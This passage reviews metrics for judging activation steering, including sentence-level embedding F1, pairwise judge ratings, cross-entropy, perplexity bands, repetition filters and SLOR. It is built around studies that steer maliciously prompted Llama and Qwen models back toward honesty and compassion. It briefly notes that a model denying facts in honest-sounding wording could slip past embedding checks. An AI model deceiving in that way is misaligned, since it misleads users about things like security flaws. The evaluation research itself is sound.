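For compassion, they embedded each whole response and took a single cosine, because compassion builds up over a response. For honesty, they compared sentences, because a truthful sentence can stand next to a deceptive one. If $S$ is the set of sentences in the steered answer and $A$ the set in the aligned answer, the calculation is

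$$P = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max_{a\in A}\cos(s,a), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\max_{s\in S}\cos(s,a), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the average similarity between each steered sentence and the aligned sentence most similar to it. It falls when the steered answer contains something the aligned answer doesn't. Recall, $R$, is the average similarity between each aligned sentence and the steered sentence most similar to it, and it falls when the steered answer leaves something out. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the two, so it can't be high if either is low.

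Suppose a steered answer about the code review has two sentences and the aligned answer has three. The similarities here are invented.

| Steered sentence | "I overlooked a SQL injection flaw." | "I should have warned you before the merge." | "Please change your database passwords." |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I missed a SQL injection flaw." | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "The code is otherwise well organised." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

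The best matches in the rows are 0.9 and 0.5, which average to a precision of 0.70. The best matches in the columns are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, which average to a recall of 0.60, so $F_1$ is 0.65. Recall is lower mainly because the steered answer never mentions the passwords.

The matching scheme predates steering. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a metric that compares a generated text with a reference text, and *WRDScore* (2024) gives that metric's formulas, which are the ones above with tokens in place of sentences. In *SMART* (2022), Amplayo, Liu and colleagues matched whole sentences because existing metrics struggled with longer texts. On a standard set of rated summaries, their metric's rankings of summarisation systems agreed with human raters more closely than any competing metric's did.

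### Where the similarity peaks

Herbster and colleagues steered Llama at each of its 80 layers, one at a time. Similarity to the aligned answers peaked around layers 23 to 26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion, close to the layers where the judge gave the highest trait scores. On Qwen, which has 64 layers, similarity for both traits peaked between layers 30 and 40, again close to where the judge's scores were highest. In a post about the same work, *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the researchers attribute the success of steering mainly to good training data and choosing the right layer, so a second way to find that layer is useful.

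This check doesn't use the judge, so its agreement with the trait scores is evidence that the answers became more honest and compassionate. But the test is fairly easy to pass. Steering at the earliest and latest layers barely improved either trait, so answers from those layers should resemble the malicious baseline, and any measure that distinguishes the two baselines should peak somewhere in the middle layers.

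The similarity also reflects the trait more than the writing. Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the judge's ratings of whether the target concept was present and the similarity of the steered text to the concept's name. They also found that a method's outputs were more similar to one another when concept presence was higher, partly because some models kept repeating the concept.

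### What embedding similarity misses

Sentence matching does not penalize repetition. Suppose the steered model drops its second sentence and writes "I missed a SQL injection flaw" ten times. Every copy matches the same aligned sentence at 0.9, so precision rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Recall stays at 0.60, so the repetitive answer gets an $F_1$ of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary answer.

*What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) describes a related problem in research on recovering speech from brain recordings. Fixed outputs that ignored the recordings still received respectable embedding-based scores, because short, repetitive or common fragments overlap with ordinary language.

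Embedding similarity can also miss bad grammar. The simplest sentence embedding averages the vectors of the words, and as *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) points out, the average is the same for any word order. "Rinse the stain in cold water" and "Water stain the cold in rinse" would therefore have a similarity of exactly 1. Newer embedding models take word order into account, but they are built to capture meaning and largely ignore the exact wording. A sentence with a wrong word ending or a missing article usually means the same as the correct version, so a good embedding model should place the two close together.

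Sentence order doesn't affect $F_1$ either, because the metric matches each sentence with the closest one anywhere in the other answer. Moving an apology ahead of any mention of what it is for would leave the score unchanged. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) lists the loss of relationships between sentences as a known problem of embedding metrics on long texts.

Negation is a more serious weakness in an honesty test. "I reported the flaw" and "I did not report the flaw" share a topic and nearly all their words, but one may be a lie and the other a confession. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated the paraphrase's similarity to the original sentence at 0.96 out of 1.

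| Embedding model | Similarity to the paraphrase | Similarity to the negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine models in this example placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and one had a tie. Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. For pairs rated 0.6 to 0.8, the models placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to its partner in 52 per cent of cases. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, the negation was closer in about 23 per cent.

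Negating a long sentence can have almost no effect on embedding similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two sentences of more than 40 words about grant funding, one saying that money "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

Embedding similarity still found the right layers in the honesty task, probably because the dishonest answers differed from the honest ones by more than a negation. The malicious prompt told the model to deflect, and an answer that changes the subject or omits the security flaw has lower recall. A model that denied each fact using the honest answer's wording would be much harder to detect.

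### Pairwise comparison and Bradley–Terry ratings

For the pairwise check, the judge read two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one, considering both the trait and the coherence of the text. Herbster and colleagues ran a tournament for each method and trait, comparing five steering strengths and the two unsteered baselines. They randomised the order of each pair because LLM judges can favour an answer for its position.

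They then turned the wins and losses into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a single number describes how strong each competitor is. On the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess, the chance that competitor $i$ beats competitor $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are their ratings. Equal ratings mean an even chance, and a lead of 191 points means a 75 per cent chance of winning. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the observed results most probable.

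Suppose a judge compares each pair of three steering strengths 100 times. The middle strength beats the low one 75 times and the high one 82 times, and the low strength beats the high one 60 times. With the average rating set to 1,500, the results are as follows.

| Steering strength | Wins out of 200 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 1,460 |
| Middle | 157 | 1,651 |
| High | 58 | 1,389 |

These ratings reproduce all three results almost exactly. If the middle strength had beaten the high one only 60 times, no set of ratings could have done so. The best fit would have predicted 67 wins for the middle strength over the low one, 68 for the middle over the high and 52 for the low over the high, none of which would match the data. Such mismatches don't show in a table of ratings, so it helps to see the win rates as well.

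Herbster and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the match results 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings each time. On both models, the ratings put the strengths in nearly the same order as the absolute scores did.

This shows that the order doesn't depend on how the judge uses a 100-point scale. A judge might score most competent answers at about 90, for example, and a direct comparison could still show differences between them. But GPT-oss-120B made both sets of judgements, so any bias towards probable text, long answers or a certain tone could affect both. The ratings are therefore not an independent check on the judge.

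The pairwise question also combined the trait with coherence. An honest answer in slightly clumsy prose could beat a polished evasion, and the rating wouldn't show which quality decided the match. A large gap in ratings also doesn't imply a large gap in quality. If a judge notices a tiny difference and picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time, the ratings differ by 382 points.

A forced choice can produce a winner even when the judge scores the two responses almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of responses on a 10-point scale. The mean gap between the two responses was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one side significantly higher overall. When the same judges had to pick a winner, their choices often flipped when they judged the same pair again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports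 that adding a distracting feature to a response changed pairwise preferences far more often than absolute scores. So when the two formats disagree, the pairwise result isn't necessarily better.

Herbster and colleagues also compared steered answers with those of the unsteered model on AlpacaEval, a pairwise benchmark of ordinary instructions. They adjusted the win rates for answer length. A win rate of 50 per cent means that steering did no measurable harm.

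In a third task, the malicious prompt told the model to be abusive. With uniform steering at a strength of 3, Llama's answers scored 85.0 for non-toxicity and 90.5 for coherence, close to the aligned baseline's 89.2 and 93.5. But on AlpacaEval, the same method at the same strength won only 6 per cent of comparisons. Mirror steering won between 49 and 53 per cent at every strength tested.

The two experiments steered at different layers, 26 and 29, so their figures don't describe exactly the same model. Still, a judge given only answers to the malicious-prompt task can easily miss severe damage elsewhere. Reference likelihood would miss it too if researchers scored only those answers.

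### Cross-entropy on Llama

Herbster and colleagues generated answers at several steering strengths and had the unsteered model score the first 50 tokens of each answer under the aligned prompt. On Llama, for most combinations of method and trait, cross-entropy was lowest near the strength they had chosen from the judge's scores.

Such a minimum would likely appear even if steering never improved the writing. Without steering, the answer is evasive and therefore improbable under an honest prompt. Steering makes the answer more honest and so more probable, until damage to the text outweighs the gain. These invented figures split the cross-entropy above the aligned baseline into the part due to evasiveness and the part due to damage.

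| Steering strength | Excess from dishonesty (nats) | Excess from damaged writing (nats) | Total excess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Low | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| High | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The total is lowest at the middle strength, although the writing is already worse there than at the low strength. The minimum is a compromise between expression of the trait and quality of the writing. The judge-based rule also balances the two, which may be why the two methods often chose similar strengths.

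The exception was uniform steering towards honesty, where cross-entropy rose with strength. The researchers used a strength of 4, on a range from 1 to 5, for their later conversations with this method, but they would have picked a weaker one if they had gone by cross-entropy.

The rise in cross-entropy under uniform steering may have reflected real damage. Uniform steering alters every token, including those that were already honest, and Herbster and colleagues found that it lowered Llama's results on all three of their capability benchmarks even at the chosen settings. Target-projection steering towards honesty also hurt Llama's capabilities, but its cross-entropy did not reveal this. Llama's activations for neutral prompts often fall near or below the honesty boundary, so the method also alters ordinary answers that have nothing to do with deception, and the likelihood check did not score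 those answers.

Herbster and colleagues also write that embedding similarity and cross-entropy identify the same best layers. Their embedding results compare layers, but their cross-entropy results compare strengths at a fixed layer. The cross-entropy results can therefore support the choice of strength, but they can't confirm which layer to steer.

### Cross-entropy on Qwen

On Qwen3.6-27B, likelihood and the judge's coherence scores gave conflicting results. Cross-entropy stayed well above the aligned baseline for both traits. For honesty, it stayed near the malicious baseline even though the two selective methods had coherence scores of 92 and 93. The judge's scores for Qwen's unsteered answers partly explain this conflict.

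| Task | Baseline | Target trait | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Aligned | 94 | 95 |
| Honesty | Malicious | 31 | 94 |
| Compassion | Aligned | 83 | 95 |
| Compassion | Malicious | 20 | 91 |

In the honesty task, the two baselines differ by 63 points in honesty and by 1 in coherence. If cross-entropy measured only writing quality, their scores would be almost the same. The malicious answers had much higher cross-entropy, so it must also measure the trait, or at least how well an answer fits the aligned prompt. A high cross-entropy on this task is therefore weak evidence of bad prose.

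Remaining dishonesty probably explains part of the excess cross-entropy in the honesty task. A similar explanation works less well for compassion, where steering brought the trait score to within about 8 points of the aligned baseline but cross-entropy stayed well above the baseline level.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of baseline. The reference model wrote the aligned answers itself, under the same prompt used for scoring, and the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.6, which favours the model's most probable words. An equally honest and well-written answer from anyone else would probably score worse. One could measure the difference by scoring honest answers to the same questions written by people or another model. The gap may also come from subtle damage that the judge missed, and the published scores can't separate the two explanations.

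The earlier version of the paper used a different Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, and found a much clearer pattern. Cross-entropy for uniform steering fell to a minimum near the best strength and then rose, while for the selective methods it declined steadily towards the aligned baseline. The honesty scenarios also changed between versions, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, agreement between likelihood and a judge on one model doesn't guarantee agreement on another, even with the same steering methods and formula.

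### Repetition after the first 50 tokens

Herbster and colleagues argue that steering should act throughout a response, because earlier research found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. But their likelihood check covers only the opening, where a model may still be restating the question or offering sympathy. The check could therefore miss a full confession or a return to evasion later in the response.

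The window also misses repetition, the clearest fault they report. They tested steering in longer conversations, with 20 honesty scenarios of five turns each and 40 compassion scenarios of ten turns. They counted how many four-word sequences in each turn had already appeared in earlier ones, and counted a sentence as reused if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any sentence from an earlier turn. Embedding similarity can detect repetition when used to compare a model's sentences with each other, but not with an aligned answer.

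Unsteered models also repeat themselves more as a conversation goes on, because there is more earlier text to match. Uniform steering added the most repetition. Mirror steering added the least, and in the honesty task it stayed close to the honest baseline. The judge's scores showed a problem only in the compassion task, where coherence under uniform steering declined over the ten turns. In the honesty task, coherence scores stayed close to the baseline for all three methods, although uniform steering was again the most repetitive.

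Scoring every token of every turn might not reveal the problem, because a reference model with the earlier turns in its context would assign low surprisal to the repeated sentences.

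## Corrections and the choice of steering strength

Researchers can correct the likelihood score by comparing it with a baseline, reporting a second number beside it, or looking at individual tokens instead of the average. Each correction removes only some errors, and the rest matter most when researchers use the score to help choose how strongly to steer.

### Subtracting a matched baseline

A raw cross-entropy score depends on the reference model, its tokenizer and the prompts as well as on steering. Subtracting the score of unsteered responses to the same prompts removes most of these influences:

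$$\Delta H = H_{\text{steered}} - H_{\text{unsteered}}$$

The ratio of the two perplexities is $e^{\Delta H}$. In the first test by Pan and colleagues, plain steering raised mean perplexity from 2.27 to 2.48, a ratio of 1.09, so $\Delta H$ was roughly 0.09 nats.

It helps to subtract the unsteered value from the steered value for each prompt. Suppose unsteered responses average 0.5 nats on a factual question and 2.5 on a request for a poem, and steering raises these to 0.7 and 2.7. The prompts differ by 2 nats, but the change is 0.2 for both. If the steered and unsteered responses came from different prompts, the variation between prompts could easily hide a change that small.

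The difference still includes both intended change and damage, and a fall in entropy can hide a divergence. Changes in length also affect the difference. Macocco and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity of some instruction-tuned models partly to their shorter replies.

### Setting a lower limit as well

A researcher who sets only an upper limit on perplexity will accept any text that is more predictable than the baseline. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) shows how perplexity can either rise or fall. Its method pushes a model's token scores towards the style of a chosen text, such as *Don Quixote*. The method has a strength setting, $\lambda$, similar to the one in steering, but it isn't steering because it leaves the activations unchanged.

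| Strength $\lambda$ | Perplexity under the base model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4 |
| 0.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.8 | Over 1,500 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2,400 to 2,600 |

The halving of perplexity at 0.1 may be an improvement, as the paper describes it, but repetition or stock phrases could also cause it, so someone should read the text before accepting that setting. A two-sided band would prompt this check by flagging text with perplexity far below the baseline as well as far above it.

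The expected information hypothesis supports using such a band, but the interval that Meister and colleagues tested is too narrow for this purpose. It extends one standard deviation either side of the model's entropy, so if surprisal follows a bell curve, about 32 per cent of the model's own random responses fall outside it. Limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the unsteered responses would reject only 5 per cent of them, though the upper limit should be higher if the target trait is rare.

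A band works better on individual responses than on their average. If half the responses loop at 0.2 nats per token and the other half are garbled at 2.2, the average is 1.2, which might equal the baseline. Applied to each response, a band from 0.6 to 1.8 would reject all of them. It would still accept bland text that is only slightly too predictable, and nonsense whose per-token average happens to fall within the band.

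### Reporting entropy

Subtracting the steered model's entropy from its score gives the KL divergence, which doesn't reward a model just for producing less varied text. But the divergence alone doesn't detect repetitive loops, so it is safer to report the entropy too.

When the next-token probabilities aren't available, word-count entropy is a rough substitute. Pynadath and colleagues suggest judging diffusion models by the entropy range of the middle half of real web pages, which is 5.37 to 5.55. That range doesn't work for short replies, because the entropy of a text with $T$ tokens can't exceed $\log T$. A 50-token reply can reach at most 3.9. It is fairer to compare steered replies with unsteered replies of the same length.

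### Counting repetition

The type-token ratio, which had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency in Macocco and colleagues' study, detects the loops that likelihood favours. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, use a stricter filter. They steer Llama and Qwen models towards a verb tense, such as the past, or an aspect, such as the progressive ("is driving"). An output passes the filter only if it contains a verb and meets all of these limits:

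| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Repetition of single words | Below 0.25 |
| Repetition of two-word sequences | Below 0.3 |
| Repetition of four-word sequences | Below 0.2 |
| Diversity | Above 0.5 |

Diversity is the product $(1-r_2)(1-r_3)(1-r_4)$, where $r_n$ is the repetition rate for sequences of $n$ words. It can catch text that only just passes the other tests. For example, rates of 0.29, 0.25 and 0.19 give a diversity of 0.43, which is too low.

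These limits suit single sentences. An ordinary page of prose repeats "the" and "of" so often that it would probably fail the single-word test. The filter also checks each output separately, so it can miss repetition across outputs. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the present tense and asked for a random sentence in three different ways, all three answers began "I am a 25-year-old", though none of them repeated itself much.

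Repetition and perplexity can rise together. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered only a random subset of tokens. When they steered Gemma-2 2B away from toxic language, perplexity under GPT-2 and the share of recurring three- and four-word sequences both rose as they steered more tokens. They also used a repetition penalty during sampling, which may have prevented the long loops that lower perplexity.

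### Looking at individual tokens

An average can hide a short breakdown. Suppose a 200-token reply averages 1.2 nats per token except for 20 garbled tokens at 5 nats. The overall average is 1.58, which might pass. A researcher could instead average over every run of $w$ tokens and report the worst:

$$W = \max_{s}\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=s}^{s+w-1} -\log P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c)$$

With a window of 20 tokens, $W$ is 5 nats. The lowest window is just as useful, because it can reveal a loop that starts halfway through a reply.

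The highest window also picks out names and words for the target trait, and it tends to rise with length because a longer text has more chances of an extreme window. The median surprisal is less sensitive to a few unusual words, but it would miss the 20 garbled tokens. Plotting the surprisal of every token avoids choosing between these measures, but someone has to look at the plots.

### Correcting for word frequency

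Linguists met the problem of rare words before steering existed. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are equally acceptable sentences, but a language model gives the second a much lower probability. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, tested several corrections, including the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein had proposed in 2012 for another task:

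$$\text{SLOR}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log P_{\text{ref}}(y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_{\text{freq}}(y_t)\right]$$

$P_{\text{freq}}(y_t)$ is how often the word occurs in a large collection of text, regardless of context. SLOR therefore measures how much the context helps to predict the words, and a higher value is better. If "yak" has a surprisal of 9 nats in its sentence and 14 nats from its frequency alone, it contributes 5 nats. "Cat" also contributes 5 nats if its surprisal is 5 nats in its sentence and 10 nats from its frequency alone.

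Lau and colleagues made sentences of varying quality by machine-translating good ones into another language and back. They asked people to rate the results and compared the average ratings with scores from a small neural network. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, ran a similar test on 2,955 texts that four systems had shortened automatically.

| Sentences | Correlation of average log-probability with ratings | Correlation of SLOR with ratings |
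|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus, translated and back | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| English Wikipedia, translated and back | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| German Wikipedia, translated and back | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Automatically shortened texts | 0.40 | 0.45 |

One person's ratings of the British sentences had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average of everyone else's, so a correlation of 0.53 is better than it looks. SLOR did much worse, at 0.23 to 0.25, on examples that linguists had written to illustrate points of grammar.

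Perplexity had an absolute correlation of only 0.33 with the ratings of the shortened texts, although it is calculated from the same probabilities as the average log-probability. The exponential in perplexity stretches out the worst scores, making a linear relationship with a three-point rating scale less likely, which is a good reason to report cross-entropy.

Lau and colleagues also scored sentences by their worst words, after adjusting for word frequency. On English Wikipedia, the third-worst word's score correlated with the ratings at 0.62, and the worst word's score at 0.51. Averaging the adjusted scores of all the words gave a correlation of 0.59, so the frequency adjustment probably contributed more than the focus on bad words.

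Linguists still use SLOR. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) computes it for a phrase given the words before it, and counts frequencies with the language model's own tokenizer. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) conditions on a whole preceding sentence. A steering study would need to condition on the user's question and to count frequencies by token, since tokens can be parts of words. SLOR might help less with such tokens, though. When Kann and colleagues split words into pieces, its advantage over the average log-probability fell from 0.05 to 0.02.

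SLOR would reduce the penalty for a word such as "sailors", but it makes some repetitive loops look better. After a few copies of "yak", each further copy has almost no surprisal in context, while its surprisal based on frequency alone is still 14 nats. SLOR uses the difference, so each copy contributes close to 14 nats, much more than an ordinary word in good prose.

### Thresholds in practice

*Steering Without Breaking* generates 200 samples at each of 20 steering strengths. It then picks the strength that produces the most of the target trait, among those with perplexity below 100 and judged fluency at least half the unsteered level. This table shows how differently the perplexity limit works on each of the four diffusion models tested. The last two columns give rank correlations with judged fluency.

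| Model | Unsteered perplexity | Rise needed to reach 100 (nats) | Perplexity and fluency | Share of distinct two-word sequences and fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 46.0 | 0.78 | −0.78 | −0.06 |
| SEDD | 48.1 | 0.73 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
| DREAM | 8.6 | 2.45 | −0.88 | 0.45 |
| LLaDA | 7.1 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 0.93 |

The limit allows perplexity to double on MDLM and to rise nearly twelvefold on DREAM. One DREAM setting, which steered towards sports, had a perplexity of 43.1 and an average fluency of 1.00, the lowest possible score. It passed because the paper applied only the perplexity limit to DREAM in that comparison. Comparing the setting with a matched baseline would have shown a rise of 1.6 nats.

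An upper limit on perplexity can't catch repetitive text. On LLaDA, steering several traits at once at a constant strength lowered average perplexity from 7.1 to 5.3, while fluency fell from 3.56 to 2.20. The paper attributes the low perplexity to repetition and relies on judged fluency for this model instead. Even a two-sided band might miss the problem, because log perplexity drops by only 0.29 nats. The share of distinct two-word sequences tracked fluency very closely on LLaDA but not on MDLM, so a repetition check can't replace perplexity for every model.

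The fluency requirement is also lenient, because the judge's scale starts at 1 instead of 0. For LLaDA, the minimum is half the unsteered fluency, or 1.78, which is below the 2 that the judge's instructions define as "mostly incoherent". For MDLM, the minimum is 1.16, barely above gibberish. The repetitive LLaDA text, which averages 2.20, meets both requirements.

For each task, Klerings and colleagues try every layer and a range of strengths. After removing outputs that fail the repetition filter, they choose the combination that produces the most outputs with the right tense or aspect. They report the relative change in perplexity only after making this choice, and describe it as minor for 19 of the 28 chosen combinations. A relative change adjusts for the baseline, but it reveals repetition only if the researcher treats a large fall as a warning. In this study, the filter is used to catch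 repetition instead.

Eshraghi and colleagues choose the strength that raises the target emotion most while preserving fluency. The best strength was higher when they steered fewer tokens, so a strength chosen for one share of tokens doesn't carry over to another.

### What selection does to the score

A search for the strongest trait under a perplexity limit tends to choose a setting close to that limit. *Steering Without Breaking* lists 28 chosen settings for MDLM and SEDD with a method that steers during only part of generation. Eleven of them have a perplexity of 90 or more, about twice the unsteered level. The limit therefore largely determines how much the chosen setting damages the text, as well as guarding against rare failures.

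Choosing the setting with the lowest measured perplexity also makes that setting look better than it is. Suppose 200 combinations of layer and strength all produce equally good text, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The lowest of the 200 scores will be about 0.27 nats too low on average, which makes the perplexity look about 24 per cent lower than it is. Scoring more responses reduces this error, and scoring the chosen setting again on new prompts removes the bias.

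Testing on new prompts doesn't correct systematic errors. Suppose 97 of 100 settings produce ordinary text that scores between 1.1 and 1.9 nats, and the other three produce looping text that scores 0.3. A random choice would land on a looping setting 3 per cent of the time, but choosing the lowest score would do so every time, including on new prompts. Perplexity might rank the 97 ordinary settings very well and still lead to the worst possible choice, because choosing the lowest score favours settings whose scores are wrongly low.

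The same applies to any measure, including an LLM judge. The best protection is to check the chosen setting with a measure that wasn't used to choose it, and to read some of the text that setting produces.

### Four outputs compared

These replies to the coffee-stain question come from four imaginary steering settings. All four settings steer towards the sea.

| Output | Text |
|---|---|
| Natural | Rinse it in cold water as sailors rinse off brine. |
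| Looping | "The sea", thirty times |
| Bland | There are many different ways to remove a stain, and the best method will depend on your specific situation. |
| Broken | Rinse it with in cold waters the stain is rub. |

Suppose unsteered responses have a cross-entropy and an entropy of 1.2 nats, a researcher accepts scores from 0.6 to 1.8, and each reply is typical of its setting. All figures except the type-token ratios are invented.

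| Measure | Natural | Looping | Bland | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Difference from baseline | +0.8 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Two-sided band | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Entropy | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| KL divergence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median surprisal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
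| Highest three-word window | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| SLOR | 7.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

With only an upper limit, the researcher would accept the looping and bland replies. Adding the lower limit rejects the looping reply and leaves only the bland one, which doesn't mention the sea. If the loop had stopped after six copies, it would have averaged about 0.9 nats and passed as well.

The looping and bland replies have the smallest divergence, and only their low entropy shows that something is wrong in both. The type-token ratio detects only the loop. Ranking by the highest window puts the natural reply last because that reply contains "sailors", while ranking by the median correctly puts the broken reply last.

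SLOR is the only measure that ranks the natural reply first, mostly because rare words such as "brine" and "sailors" raise its score. But a setting that produced "brine" sixty times would have a SLOR of nearly 14, higher than any of the four.

Combining the measures works better. Only the natural reply has a type-token ratio above 0.5, an entropy above 0.8 and a median surprisal below 1.5. But limits that separate four known outputs are easy to find and may not work on new ones. The natural reply would also still meet all three limits if "cold water" were replaced with "cold gravy".
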